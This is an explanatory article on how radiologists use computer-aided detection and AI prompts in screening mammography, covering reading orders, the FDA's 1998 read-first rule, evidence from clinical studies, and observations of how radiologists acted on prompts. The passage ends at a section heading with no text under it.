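# Second-reader and concurrent use of detection aids in radiology, and the radiologist's independent search

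## How a mammogram is read, and where a detection aid can enter

Detection aids are computer programs that mark possible abnormalities on a medical image for the person reading it to examine. They have been used longest in breast screening. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first one for mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast, in 1998, on the condition that the radiologist finish reading without help before seeing any marks. Radiologists usually call the older products computer-aided detection (CAD) and the later ones, which use deep learning, AI. Many of the later products show their output while the radiologist is still reading. The effect of this change on patients depends on how much the radiologist's own search contributes to the result.

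### The screening read

A standard screening mammogram has four images. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on screening and symptomatic breast imaging* (2025) specifies two views of each breast: craniocaudal (from above) and mediolateral oblique (at a slant from the side). The reader looks for masses, clusters of tiny calcium deposits (microcalcifications) and distortions in the normal tissue pattern, and compares the images with the woman's earlier mammograms where the clinic has them. The read ends in a decision either to call the woman back for further tests (a recall) or to return her to routine screening. Only the further tests can establish whether she has cancer.

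Very few screened women have cancer. English screening found 19,291 cancers in 2024/25, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women screened, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). The year before, 68,664 women were referred for further checks, roughly 3.5% of those screened, and about three in four of them did not have cancer; 16,677 did (NHS England, 2025). American radiologists recall a much higher proportion of women. In *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023) analysed 2.3 million examinations from 2011 to 2018. They found that with ordinary digital mammography, radiologists recalled 10.3% of women and detected 5.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations, or about one cancer for every 19 recalls. England invites women only every three years and starts at about 50, which probably explains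 part of the difference in cancers found. In both countries, radiologists read more than 100 examinations for each cancer they find.

### Overlooked cancers and dismissed cancers

Some cancers that screening misses are visible on the old images once somebody knows where to look. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) cite reviews of interval cancers, which are cancers found between two screening rounds. In these reviews, 16% to 27% of the cancers showed an abnormality on the previous films. The paper distinguishes cancers the reader overlooked, perhaps by never looking at the place properly, from those where the reader saw something but dismissed it as harmless.

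Eye tracking gives this distinction some experimental support. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded where clinicians looked while searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, and sorted the missed nodules into three groups, which *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* illustrates with a breast finding. In a search error the eyes never land on the target, in a recognition error they land on it only briefly, and in a decision error the reader looks at it for longer but still does not report it. Kundel and Nodine set the threshold between a brief and a long look at 600 milliseconds of gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that, by this threshold, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. Search and recognition errors correspond to overlooked cancers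 and decision errors to dismissed ones, so the chest X-ray misses were split roughly evenly between the two kinds.

How misses divide among the three errors is less certain in mammography. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the traditional view that the three are about equally common in breast, bone and lung images. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* objects that a single time limit may put misses in the wrong group, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. The imaging technology also matters. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that in tomosynthesis, which images the breast as a stack of thin slices, missed masses were mostly recognition errors, whereas missed microcalcifications were split evenly between search and recognition errors.

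Chen, Dong and Gale (2014), in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, examined British test results for three sets of 120 difficult cases that about 700 breast readers had each reported. The readers missed 16% of the malignant cases, reporting 11.45% as normal and 4.12% as benign. A reader who reports "benign" has seen something and dismissed it, so at least a quarter of these misses were dismissals. The share could be higher, because the cancers reported as normal may have been either overlooked or seen and dismissed.

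The two failures require different help. A correctly placed mark can draw the radiologist's attention to a cancer they overlooked. If they have already examined the spot and judged it harmless, the mark adds little beyond the fact that a program classed it as suspicious. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, the program correctly marked 119 cancers, but the readers still decided against recall for 22 of them.

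### What the software puts on the screen

A detection aid's basic output is a prompt, a mark on the suspicious place in the image. In ImageChecker, the system that Gilbert and colleagues tested, an asterisk stood for a possible mass, a triangle for microcalcifications, and a four-pointed star for both. A larger symbol meant a higher estimated probability of cancer. Later products often score the whole examination as well. The system in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, a review of cases from the Norwegian screening programme, marks locations and scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer.

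Every such program displays a prompt only above a set threshold, and a lower threshold catches more cancers but produces more false marks. Gilbert and colleagues set theirs so that the program marked about 85% of malignant masses and 98% of malignant calcifications. At that setting, it produced an average of 1.5 false mass marks and 1.0 false calcification marks per four-film case. Among 1,000 women, nine of whom would have cancer at the English rate, the program would make about 2,500 false marks. Even if it marked every cancer on both views, fewer than one mark in a hundred would be correct.

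Better software makes fewer false marks, but many positives will still be false because few screened women have cancer. If a clinic treats the highest 5% of AI scores as positive, 50 of every 1,000 women will be positive, and at most about nine of them will have cancer. Even a program that ranked every cancer at the top would therefore flag about 41 women without cancer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that with a real system, slightly under 90% of such positives are not cancer.

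Working with prompts therefore mostly means dismissing them. Gilbert and colleagues trained their readers for this with practice sets in which the share of cancers fell in steps from 25% to 5%. In the study, 64% of normal cases had at least one prompt, and the readers correctly chose not to recall 93% of those cases.

If the program leaves a place unprompted, its evidence there stayed below the threshold. For a whole examination, a result below the threshold is quite informative. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* tabulates several studies, including Lang's 2021 study of 9,581 examinations with 68 cancers, or one cancer in 141 examinations. About 5,080 examinations fell below the threshold, including seven with cancers that the AI missed, so the chance of cancer in this group was about one in 730. A radiologist who knew nothing else about a woman would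 have good reason to be reassured by such a result.

But a radiologist looking at a suspicious shadow also knows what it looks like, and the program misses some kinds of finding more often than others. Six of the seven cancers in Lang's study were spiculated masses (masses with radiating spikes) in dense breasts. In *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*, which tested one AI product on a cancer type that often forms no clear lump, the program found all 34 calcifications but only 55% of the 22 distortions. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a missing prompt should carry a lot of weight when the finding is a calcification and little when it is a distortion. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the cancers that only the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that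 only the human readers missed.

### The reading orders

In an unaided read, the radiologist examines the images completely and reaches a decision before seeing any output from the aid. This read includes an independent search, in which the radiologist looks over the whole image without being guided by prompts. A radiologist can also search independently with prompts on the screen, but it is then harder to be sure that the search happened.

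In **second-reader use**, the radiologist searches the mammogram unaided and decides what to report before displaying the aid's prompts. The radiologist then returns to the marked places and adds any finding that now seems warranted. Gilbert and colleagues followed this order, with readers noting abnormalities on a form before opening the prompts.

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) defines **concurrent reading** as reading with the aid's output available at any time during the interpretation. The definition allows a full independent search but does not require one, so a radiologist may search the whole image before looking at the marks or start from the marks. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, a paper on CT lung screening, describes a version in which the radiologist begins by accepting or rejecting the software's marks.

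In **first-reader use**, the radiologist looks only or mainly at what the aid has marked. *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening* points out that this could save the most time but requires the most accurate software, because nobody checks the rest of the image. In *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023) wrote that regulators had not yet licensed any system for this use in the clinic, and worried that junior radiologists on call might use other products this way anyway.

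An aid can also work **on request**. The program has already analysed the images but displays nothing until the radiologist selects a place and asks for its assessment. Under the FDA's wording, this would count as concurrent reading, since the output is available throughout. In practice it is nearly the opposite of prompting, because the radiologist looks first and the software then assesses only the places the radiologist selects.

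One case can illustrate these orders. A woman has a faint 9 mm mass with indistinct margins in dense tissue. The program does not mark the mass and places two false prompts elsewhere.

In second-reader use, the outcome depends on the unaided read. If the radiologist finds the mass and decides on recall, the prompts that follow should not change that decision. Gilbert and colleagues cite several studies that make this point, and their own readers recalled 29 cancers that had no prompt in the right place. If the radiologist overlooks the mass, the prompts lead only to two harmless spots and the cancer stays missed. The aid has done this woman no harm, provided that the radiologist searched as carefully as they would have without it.

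With concurrent reading, the radiologist may see the two false prompts from the start. They can still find the mass, but only if they search the unmarked tissue as carefully as the marked tissue. If the missing prompt then makes them doubt the finding, they have no earlier decision, made without the aid, to rely on. Experiments can test whether radiologists do search that carefully.

In first-reader use, the aid's marks determine where the radiologist looks. The mass is outside the marked places, so the radiologist will examine it only by luck. At the settings Gilbert and colleagues used, a radiologist who looked only at marks could find at most about 85 of every 100 malignant masses.

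If the program shows its results only on request, the outcome depends on whether the radiologist notices the mass. A radiologist who doesn't notice it won't ask about it. One who notices it but is unsure will ask, and the program will wrongly return a low score or no result. The error is most harmful in this second case because the radiologist is still undecided.

If the program had marked the mass, a radiologist who overlooked it would have had another chance to find it with either second-reader or concurrent use, which is the benefit to weigh against the risk.

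### The other "second reader"

In breast screening, "second reader" often means a person. The official guidance *Breast screening* requires English services to have two people read every mammogram. The second may read blind, without knowing the first reader's opinion. If the two disagree, a third reader or a small group usually decides, which is called arbitration. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' audit guide *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, double reading finds about 10% more cancers.

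A second human reader searches the whole examination and reaches a separate decision. Software used as a second reader supplies marks, and the radiologist who has just read the case decides whether to act on them. A radiologist who dismissed a cancer on the first read can therefore dismiss it again when the software marks it.

"First reader" has a similar ambiguity. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI replaced the first of two readers, and the "second reader" was human. Across 1,760 screening observations, the humans missed cancer 45 times. The AI had also missed it in 32 of these. In the other 13, the AI had flagged the cancer and the human rejected the finding.

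### Measuring a reader

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall. The recall rate is the share of all screened women who are called back. In American figures from Onega and colleagues, radiologists detected 5.3 cancers per 1,000 digital mammograms and missed 0.8, where a missed cancer is one diagnosed within twelve months of a negative result and before the next screen. Sensitivity was therefore 5.3 out of 6.1, or about 87%. Radiologists recalled 103 women per 1,000 mammograms, about 98 of whom did not have cancer. Since about 994 women in total did not have cancer, specificity was about 90%.

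A reader can raise sensitivity by recalling more women, but this lowers specificity. To compare readers regardless of how readily they recall, researchers ask them to rate their suspicion of each case, then plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under that curve, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of cancer cases from normal ones. An AUC of 0.8 means that a randomly chosen cancer case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal case 80% of the time. Because the AUC also averages over cut-offs that no clinic would use, the FDA recommends reporting it with the sensitivity and specificity of the actual recall decision.

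Most AUC figures for detection aids come from reader studies, in which several radiologists read the same cases with and without the aid, either in one sitting or in sessions weeks apart. These studies are convenient because the researchers know in advance which cases contain cancer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* notes that in a clinical trial, a missed cancer remains unknown unless it surfaces later. To keep the number of cases manageable, reader studies usually include a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see, and the FDA warns that this is likely to change how the radiologists perform.

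## The 1998 rule that the radiologist reads first

### From the 1996 workshop to the approval

The rule had a precedent in cervical screening. In 1995, the FDA approved the first two computer systems for checking Pap smears, which are slides of cells from the cervix. Laboratories could use the systems only to recheck slides that a person had already examined and called negative. A system could therefore change a negative result to positive but not a positive result to negative.

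Max Robinowitz of the FDA described these approvals in January 1996, at a public workshop that opened the agency's work on guidance for computer aids to diagnosis. According to the FDA's summary (1996), Robert Schmidt of the University of Chicago proposed a similar role for software in mammography. He estimated that radiologists miss about 30% of breast cancers. A second human reader could find up to 15% more cancers, but only about 5% of American practices had one. Chicago's software marked about 85% of cancers, with one or two false marks per image, and about half of the lesions that radiologists had missed in the clinic. Schmidt thought the software was good enough to use in clinics as a second reader, provided that the radiologist kept the final decision.

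Another speaker, Paul Krieger of Corning Clinical Laboratories, a large provider of Pap tests, warned that people who read slides with these systems might become complacent and detect less. David Zahniser of Cytyc Corporation pointed out that people in a trial pay more attention than usual. He therefore wanted trials to have two arms, one with the aid and one without, so that vigilance would rise equally in both. He also advised developers to consider whether the aid would raise or lower vigilance in ordinary use.

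In the afternoon discussion, participants argued that a system that only aids a diagnosis should not have to meet the same standards as one that makes it. By that argument, a product used after the radiologist's own reading clearly qualified for the less demanding standards.

R2 Technology, a Californian company founded in 1993 to sell the Chicago technology, applied for approval of its ImageChecker M1000 on 16 December 1997. The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reported that the FDA's Radiological Devices Panel, a committee of outside advisers, endorsed the product unanimously. The panel probably did so on 11 May 1998, at the only meeting that an FDA list shows between the application and the approval. William Sacks, an FDA medical officer, told the panel that the system could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review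 than radiologists would otherwise identify. The FDA approved the product on 26 June 1998.

The approval statement in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes a system that draws the radiologist's attention to regions of a mammogram "after the initial reading has been completed", in order to reduce "observational oversights". According to a briefing paper from the FDA's press office dated three days later (FDA, 1998), the radiologist first reviews the mammograms in the usual way, then activates ImageChecker and looks at the areas it highlights on the monitors. The radiologist then checks the same areas of the original film for anything missed that needs further evaluation.

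The equipment of the time helped keep the two readings separate. Radiologists still read mammograms on film, and the marks appeared on low-resolution copies shown on two monitors above the film viewer (Hardin, 1999, *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*). But radiologists chose when to look up at the marks, so the order depended on their discipline, and some later did not follow it.

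### The same order in later products

The FDA approved two competing mammography products, MammoReader and Second Look, in January 2002. iCAD now holds both approvals, and Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, a page that republishes FDA records, contains the agency's summary of the evidence for MammoReader. MammoReader's indication is almost word for word the same as ImageChecker's, including the phrase about the initial reading. The indication for Kodak's product, which the FDA approved in November 2004, also includes that phrase. The summary for Kodak's product is in Innolitics' *KODAK MAMMOGRAPHY CAD ENGINE*.

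The same reading order also spread beyond breast imaging. In July 2004, the FDA approved a version of ImageChecker for detecting lung nodules on chest CT. FDA's *ImageChecker® CT CAD Software System* (2004) explains that the radiologist reviews the scan before the software highlights nodules the radiologist may have missed.

The agency did not send MammoReader or the Kodak product to the advisory panel, reasoning that the applications largely duplicated information the panel had already reviewed. Their makers seem to have adopted ImageChecker's reading order without having to defend it themselves.

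Sacks described the division of labour in December 2002, at a panel meeting about a different breast device. In the transcript, FDA's *Radiological Devices Panel Meeting*, he calls mammography CAD an adjunct, meaning that its results do not by themselves determine what happens to the woman. The software's output amounts to the question "Have you looked here, here, and here", and the radiologist decides whether to do anything about it.

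### Why reading first should be safe

The case for the rule can be pieced together from these documents. It starts from the FDA's estimate that American screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it detected. About half of the missed cancers had visible signs that the radiologist overlooked. The other half had signs that looked benign. A detection aid's marks mainly help with the overlooked cancers.

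The aid is safe only if the radiologist still finds everything they would have found without it. The complete first read is meant to ensure this, because the radiologist settles on their own findings before any marks appear.

After seeing the software's marks, the radiologist may add findings but may not drop a suspicious finding from the first read because the software did not mark it. Otherwise, the aid would cause radiologists to miss some cancers while helping them find others.

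If all of this holds, every woman whom the radiologist would have recalled without the aid is still recalled with it, along with some others, so neither sensitivity nor the recall rate can fall. The FDA accepted this in its MammoReader summary on Innolitics, where it wrote that the callback rate was "necessarily increased" because the product only drew attention to additional areas.

The 1998 approval statement covers only the timing and purpose of the marks. Later documents explicitly add that radiologists should not drop a finding because the software did not mark it. The MammoReader summary describes the product as specifically intended not to change a decision to investigate a finding from the unaided read. Kodak's directions told radiologists that the lack of a mark in a suspicious region did not justify reversing a decision to investigate it. Hologic (2008), which had taken over R2's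 product, wrote in its ImageChecker manual that a user "should not be dissuaded" from investigating a finding because the software had failed to mark it. The manual also instructed users to activate the marks only after the first reading, and Hologic kept the wording about the initial reading in its manual for version 9.1.

The test results show why radiologists are barred from dismissing a finding because the software did not mark it. In the MammoReader sensitivity study, radiologists located a cancer on 322 current mammograms, and the software marked 268 of those cancers. A radiologist who dropped every unmarked finding would have dismissed the other 54, about one in six. But the ban can also lead to unnecessary recalls, because the absence of a mark is sometimes good evidence that a finding is harmless, particularly for calcifications, and radiologists may not use that evidence to decide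 against a recall.

A manufacturer can write the ban into the instructions, and researchers can check whether readers obey it. The complete first read is harder to ensure. Instructions can require the radiologist to go over the whole image before pressing the button, but they can't ensure that the radiologist searches as carefully as they would if there were no button. Hologic's manual compares ImageChecker to a spellchecker, which illustrates the problem well. A writer who knows that a spellchecker will run afterwards may still proofread the whole page, but less carefully.

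### How much a weaker first look would cost

The FDA estimated that radiologists find about 80 of 100 cancers without an aid, and reported that ImageChecker raised this to "almost 88". An aid would add eight cancers if it marked 16 of the 20 missed ones (80%) and the radiologist accepted half of those marks.

The 80% comes from R2, whose chairman, Bob Wong, told Hardin that the system could potentially recover about 80% of the cancers that physicians missed. If radiologists had accepted every correct mark, the total would have been 96. The assumption that they accept half is only an illustration, but it fits the FDA's account of the misses. Radiologists might act on marks over cancers they had overlooked but again dismiss the cancers that looked benign.

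Suppose the radiologist searches less carefully because marks will follow. If the first look finds F cancers and the aid still recovers 40% of the rest, the total is F + 0.4 × (100 − F), which equals 80 when F is about 67. The radiologist has then missed 13 cancers on the first look that they would normally find, about one in six, and the aid has only made up the loss. Patients are no better off than without the aid, and they have probably had more recalls.

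The margin is smaller if the aid marks none of the newly missed cancers. It then recovers only the original eight, so the total is F + 8, and the gain disappears when the first look finds 72 cancers, a tenth fewer than usual. This is the worst case, but something like it could happen if a hurried first look mainly missed distortions or faint masses, which detection aids mark less reliably than calcifications.

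A weaker first search doesn't reduce the total of 88 if the aid marks every cancer the radiologist newly misses and the radiologist accepts all of those marks. A radiologist who looked less carefully for calcifications because the software almost always marks them might come close to this. The effect of a weaker search therefore depends on how many cancers the radiologist newly misses and whether the aid marks them.

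### The manufacturers' studies

R2 supported its application with clinical studies in which researchers reviewed more than 40,000 mammograms. Ulissey's *Computer-aided detection in mammography* describes the best-known study of this kind, which Warren Burhenne and colleagues published in 2000. The researchers collected the mammograms of more than 1,000 women with newly detected breast cancer and looked for each woman's previous mammogram, which a radiologist had read as normal one or two years earlier. A panel of radiologists judged that the cancer was visible on 67% of the earlier mammograms, and clear enough on 27% that the woman should have been recalled. The software marked 77% of the cancers that should have led to a recall. Since 77% of 27% is about 21%, the researchers concluded that radiologists with the aid would probably have detected 21% more cancers a year or two sooner.

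This calculation counts every marked cancer as found, even though a radiologist may look again at the mark and still decide against recall. R2's publicity seems to have done the same. *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (Diagnostic Imaging, 1998) cites R2's research that radiologists overlook 15% of cancers and that the software detects up to 85% of those. Multiplying these gives 12.75%, almost exactly the 12,800 additional cancers per 100,000 that R2 claimed in Hardin's article. The FDA's own figure was lower, at fewer than eight more cancers for every 80 found.

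The makers of MammoReader used the same method with 327 women. Three radiologists, who could see the later mammograms and reports, judged whether they would have acted on the earlier image if someone had pointed out the lesion. On average, they judged 109 of the cancers actionable. The software marked 75 of these, or 23% of the 327 women. The cancers could have been found 14 months earlier on average. The FDA cautioned that the 23% figure might be too high because the radiologists knew where the cancer had appeared.

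Kodak also had eight radiologists read with the marks. The test set contained 228 cases, 76 of them with cancer. Each radiologist rated the films unaided, then saw the marks and could revise the rating, but could not change a positive to a negative. Average sensitivity rose from 71% to 75%, and the false-positive rate rose from 33% to 38%. Neither rate could have fallen under these instructions, so only the size of the increases was informative.

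In this study, the aid recovered about 14% of the cancers missed on the first look. At that rate, the gain would vanish if the share of cancers found on the first look fell from 71% to roughly 66%, a drop that a clinic would hardly notice.

Kodak's data also show that a detection aid can mark many cancers without leading radiologists to act on many more. The set included 47 earlier mammograms on which a cancer was visible in hindsight. The aid marked 18.5 of the 47, weighted by how many radiologists considered each cancer actionable, and Kodak concluded that at least 39% of missed cancers could have been diagnosed about 15 months sooner. But when the radiologists read with the marks, the weighted number of cancers they acted on rose only from 22.3 to 23.8, because they had already found most of the marked cancers on their own. They may have been unusually alert, since they had reason to expect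 more cancers than in a clinic.

The same study compared the aid with a second human reader. Pairs of radiologists, recalling a case if either wanted to, reached 85% sensitivity with a 50% false-positive rate. The software and the second radiologist found about the same number of extra cancers per additional false positive, but the radiologist found many more in total. Edward Sickles, chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, similarly told Diagnostic Imaging when ImageChecker went on sale for $179,500 that he considered it "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

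### Freer and Ulissey in Plano, Texas

Test sets could not show how the aid would perform in an ordinary clinic. In February 1999, the FDA approved the protocol for a post-approval study of ImageChecker, according to beudamed's *P970058 S003*. The same year, a community breast centre in Plano, Texas, which had just bought the system, began its own study. Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey read all 12,860 screening mammograms there over a year and published the results in 2001. They interpreted each mammogram without the aid and recorded the result, then displayed the aid's marks and re-examined the marked areas.

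They found 49 cancers. According to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography*, a report from the conference where Freer first presented the study, the radiologists and the software both detected 32, the radiologists alone detected nine, and the software alone led to the other eight. The first look had therefore found 41 cancers, and the software's marks increased that number by 19.5%. Freer and Ulissey reported that the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7% and that the share of biopsies that revealed cancer stayed at 38%. The share of early-stage cancers rose from 73% to 78%.

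These are good results, because the recalls prompted by the marks found cancer about as often as the radiologists' own. The rise in the recall rate amounts to about 154 more women, eight of whom had cancer, or one in 19. The first look had led to about 836 recalls and 41 cancers, or one in 20. To find the eight additional cancers, however, the two radiologists had to consider about 36,000 marks, an average of 2.8 per examination. Ulissey later wrote that 60 mammograms took them about 75 minutes with the aid and an hour without it.

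The nine cancers that the software did not mark are just as important for the reading order, because only the radiologists' own search could find them. If expecting marks had caused the two men to overlook eight such cancers, the centre would have gained nothing from the software, but the published figures would still have shown a gain of eight.

### What a sequential study cannot measure

Freer and Ulissey used a sequential design, in which the radiologist reads each case unaided and then, immediately afterwards, with the aid. An advantage of this design is that differences between radiologists or between groups of women cannot explain the result, because the same person reads the same images minutes apart. Many later studies followed the same order, including *Screening mammograms* by Morton, Whaley and colleagues, which covered 21,349 mammograms.

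To measure what the aid does for patients, a researcher has to compare reading with the aid to reading in a clinic that has no aid. The baseline in a sequential study is instead the first look of a radiologist who knows that marks are about to appear. If that knowledge makes the radiologist search less carefully, the first look misses more cancers that the marks can help recover, and the aid appears more useful.

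The earlier example, with 80 of 100 cancers found when no aid is available, shows how misleading this can be:

| First look | Cancers found on first look | Added after the marks | Total | Gain reported by a sequential study | True gain over having no aid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As careful as without an aid | 80 | 8 | 88 | 10% | 8 |
| Weaker; aid marks none of the new misses | 72 | 8 | 80 | 11% | 0 |
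| Weaker; aid recovers 40% of all misses | 67 | 13 | 80 | 20% | 0 |
| Weaker; aid recovers all the new misses | 72 | 16 | 88 | 22% | 8 |

The reported gain is 10% in the case where the aid finds eight more cancers and 11% in the case where it finds none, so it barely distinguishes the two. The 19.5% gain from Plano is close to the figure in the third row, where patients gain nothing. It does not rule out that patients in Plano gained nothing, but it does not show that either. With only eight cancers, chance could account for much of the difference between a gain of 10% and one of 20%, and the radiologists may have had a different miss rate from the one in the example.

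Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago raised this possibility when Freer presented the results in November 2000. According to AuntMinnie, he suggested that the radiologists might have tended to overlook microcalcifications because the software was so good at detecting them. Freer himself had said that the software's ability to find small clusters of calcifications had a profound effect on the results. If Nishikawa was right, the study may have resembled the last row of the table. The women would have lost little, since the software caught what the radiologists missed, but the study would have credited the software with cancers that the radiologists could have found without help.

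Later results from Plano offer some evidence against a growing dependence on the marks. Ulissey wrote that in later years the aid helped to find perhaps one or two additional cancers annually, although the centre was reading two to three times as many mammograms. If the first look had steadily deteriorated, the marks should have added more cancers each year. Ulissey suggests that the radiologists had become better readers, or that the first year had cleared a backlog of cancers that only the aid could catch. The radiologists may also have become quicker to dismiss marks, in which case the falling number would reveal little about their search. His informal account cannot separate these explanations.

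A sequential study can also understate the gain from the aid. Radiologists who know their first look will be scored may search harder than usual, as Zahniser warned in 1996, and leave fewer cancers for the aid to find. The study alone cannot show whether this effect or the expectation of marks was stronger.

In the MammoReader recall study, ten radiologists each read 300 screening examinations, half of them with the aid. They learned whether a case was aided only after finishing their conventional review, so they could not relax only on the aided cases. The recall rate was 15.1% without the aid and 18.1% with it. Because the conventional review was the same in both halves, the difference is a fair measure of the recalls that the marks added. But the radiologists knew on every case that marks might follow. If this made them less careful, it did so in both halves, and the comparison would not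 show it.

To detect a weaker first look, researchers need readings in which the radiologist knows no marks will come. Zahniser's two-armed trial would provide them, and so would comparing a clinic's results before and after it bought the software. But Levman (2013) argues in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that these designs can make an aid look worse than it is. He prefers sequential studies, which he calls matched, because they clearly record each cancer that the radiologist missed and the software detected.

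Levman's objection is about how researchers count missed cancers. He imagines a centre whose radiologists detect 800 cancers a year, while another 200 women are diagnosed after a negative mammogram. Its measured sensitivity is 80%. An aid then finds 100 more cancers, which the centre would otherwise have found at a later screening round. Measured sensitivity rises by less than two percentage points, to 81.8% (900 out of 1,100), although the centre is finding 12.5% more cancers. The rise is small because nobody had counted those 100 cancers as missed before the aid arrived. Had they been counted, the original sensitivity would have been 72.7% (800 out of 1,100), and the improvement about nine points.

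Levman is right about this, and it is a good reason to distrust a small change in sensitivity between two groups of women. But it doesn't settle the doubt about the sequential design. Reading the same mammogram twice removes the differences between women, yet the radiologist still does the first reading knowing that the aid's marks will follow. Levman's confidence in matched studies depends on the doubtful assumption that this first reading is as good as one done with no aid available.

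His own, more helpful remedy is to compare the number of cancers a clinic detects in its first year or round with the aid to the number it detected before, along with the tumours' size and stage. Cancers that the radiologist misses because they are expecting the aid's marks lower the count, and cancers that the marks reveal raise it, so the comparison measures the net effect.

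## How radiologists used prompts in the clinic, 2000 to 2018

Radiologists were instructed to finish reading before they opened the prompts, but in the clinic each radiologist decided when to open them. In 2018 the FDA listed failure to follow the reading protocol among the risks of such software. Busy readers may have gone straight to the prompts, or searched less carefully because prompts would follow. For mammography, the evidence that they did either is mostly expert opinion and inference from disappointing results. The researchers who watched radiologists at work describe other departures from the instructions, which could have produced some of the same results.

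### Radiologists under observation

The most detailed study of radiologists using prompts comes from an Edinburgh group that was developing an experimental detection aid called PROMAM. Hartswood and Procter (1999), in *Computer-Aided Mammography*, describe six months of fieldwork in six British screening centres that had agreed to test it. They spent two months in one centre and a week in each of the others, observing and interviewing the people who read the mammograms.

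This fieldwork was mainly about ordinary reading, but it shows how workload and staffing affected reading rules in practice. Readers went through 50 to 150 mammograms in a session, often in a quiet moment or at the end of the working day. One centre let a single reader handle a case if a backlog would otherwise delay it by more than a week. In another, only about half the cases had two readers, partly because two of the staff had got used to reading alone while nobody else was available. A rule requiring second-reader use would probably come under the same pressure, because it adds a step to every case.

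The group then tested PROMAM with five radiologists at a Scottish centre, using 2,002 archived cases, 102 of them with cancer. One radiologist read each case with prompts and another read it without. PROMAM printed its prompts on paper, and the radiologists had to examine the films, then look at the prompt sheet, then record a decision. Their training emphasised that a prompt was only a reason to look at the marked place and that they should judge any finding from the film alone. The researchers observed every session and interviewed the radiologists after the prompted ones.

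The researchers enforced this order, so the test cannot show what the radiologists would have done if left to themselves, but it does show what they did after the first look. *Prompting in practice* (Hartswood, Procter and Williams, 1998) reports that PROMAM falsely prompted 54% of cases for calcifications and 66% for masses. The radiologists soon learned to recognise typical false prompts by their shape and position on the sheet, such as the outline of a calcified blood vessel. Two of them said that they might then look back at the film less carefully or not at all. One complained that the system was always "crying wolf" at the bottom edge of the film. She sometimes didn't bother to look there properly, and worried that a real lesion might appear there one day.

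This shortcut loses part of the aid's benefit but does not affect the radiologist's first search. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer and then dismisses the correct prompt on the sheet does no worse than without the aid. If many radiologists did this, a clinic would gain little from the software.

The radiologists also tried to guess which features PROMAM would prompt. One thought she was right about half the time. Hartswood and Procter considered guessing a better way to save effort, because a radiologist can only predict a prompt after assessing the film. The habit still carries a risk. One radiologist said she had almost decided in advance not to look again at places where she expected a prompt.

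### Prompts as evidence

The radiologists also let prompts influence their judgement of findings they had already seen, which they had been trained not to do. In 11 of 16 interviews, they said prompts had affected at least one recall decision. Sometimes the prompt had shown them something they had overlooked, and sometimes they had seen the finding but were undecided, and the prompt tipped them towards recall. They also described the absence of a prompt as reassuring, although one added that the reassurance might be false.

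An earlier test, in which three radiologists commented aloud on 144 prompted cases, shows how a missing prompt could give false reassurance. One radiologist noticed differences between the two breasts that PROMAM had not prompted, and was reassured because she thought the software had checked them and ruled them out. But PROMAM did not compare the breasts. It looked for calcifications and ill-defined dense patches, so it would prompt an asymmetry only by coincidence. She had good reasons of her own for thinking the asymmetries harmless, but the missing prompt added little support.

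The recall decisions in the five-radiologist test also suggest that prompts had an influence. Hartswood and colleagues examined the cases that only one of the two radiologists recalled:

| Who recalled the case | Cases | With a prompt on the right finding | Without one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the radiologist with prompts | 69 | 35 (51%) | 34 |
| Only the radiologist without prompts | 96 | 31 (32%) | 65 |

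Radiologists who saw the prompts agreed with them more often, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). They may have noticed more of the prompted findings, used the prompts to settle doubtful ones, or both.

The totals are harder to reconcile with second-reader use, in which prompts can only add recalls. The radiologists recalled 27 fewer women with prompts than without them. Some may have dropped findings that had no prompt, but differences between the radiologists could also explain the gap, since two different people read each case and the five radiologists did not divide their time evenly between the two conditions. The table counts recalls rather than cancers, so it cannot show whether any woman would have been harmed.

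The radiologists recorded their decision only after seeing the prompt sheet, so nobody could check whether they had changed their minds. Hartswood and Procter suggested a stricter protocol. Readers would have to reach a decision before examining the prompts, and could change it afterwards only if they had decided to return the woman to routine screening. A clinic could then enforce the manufacturers' ban on dropping unmarked findings.

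### ImageChecker in everyday screening

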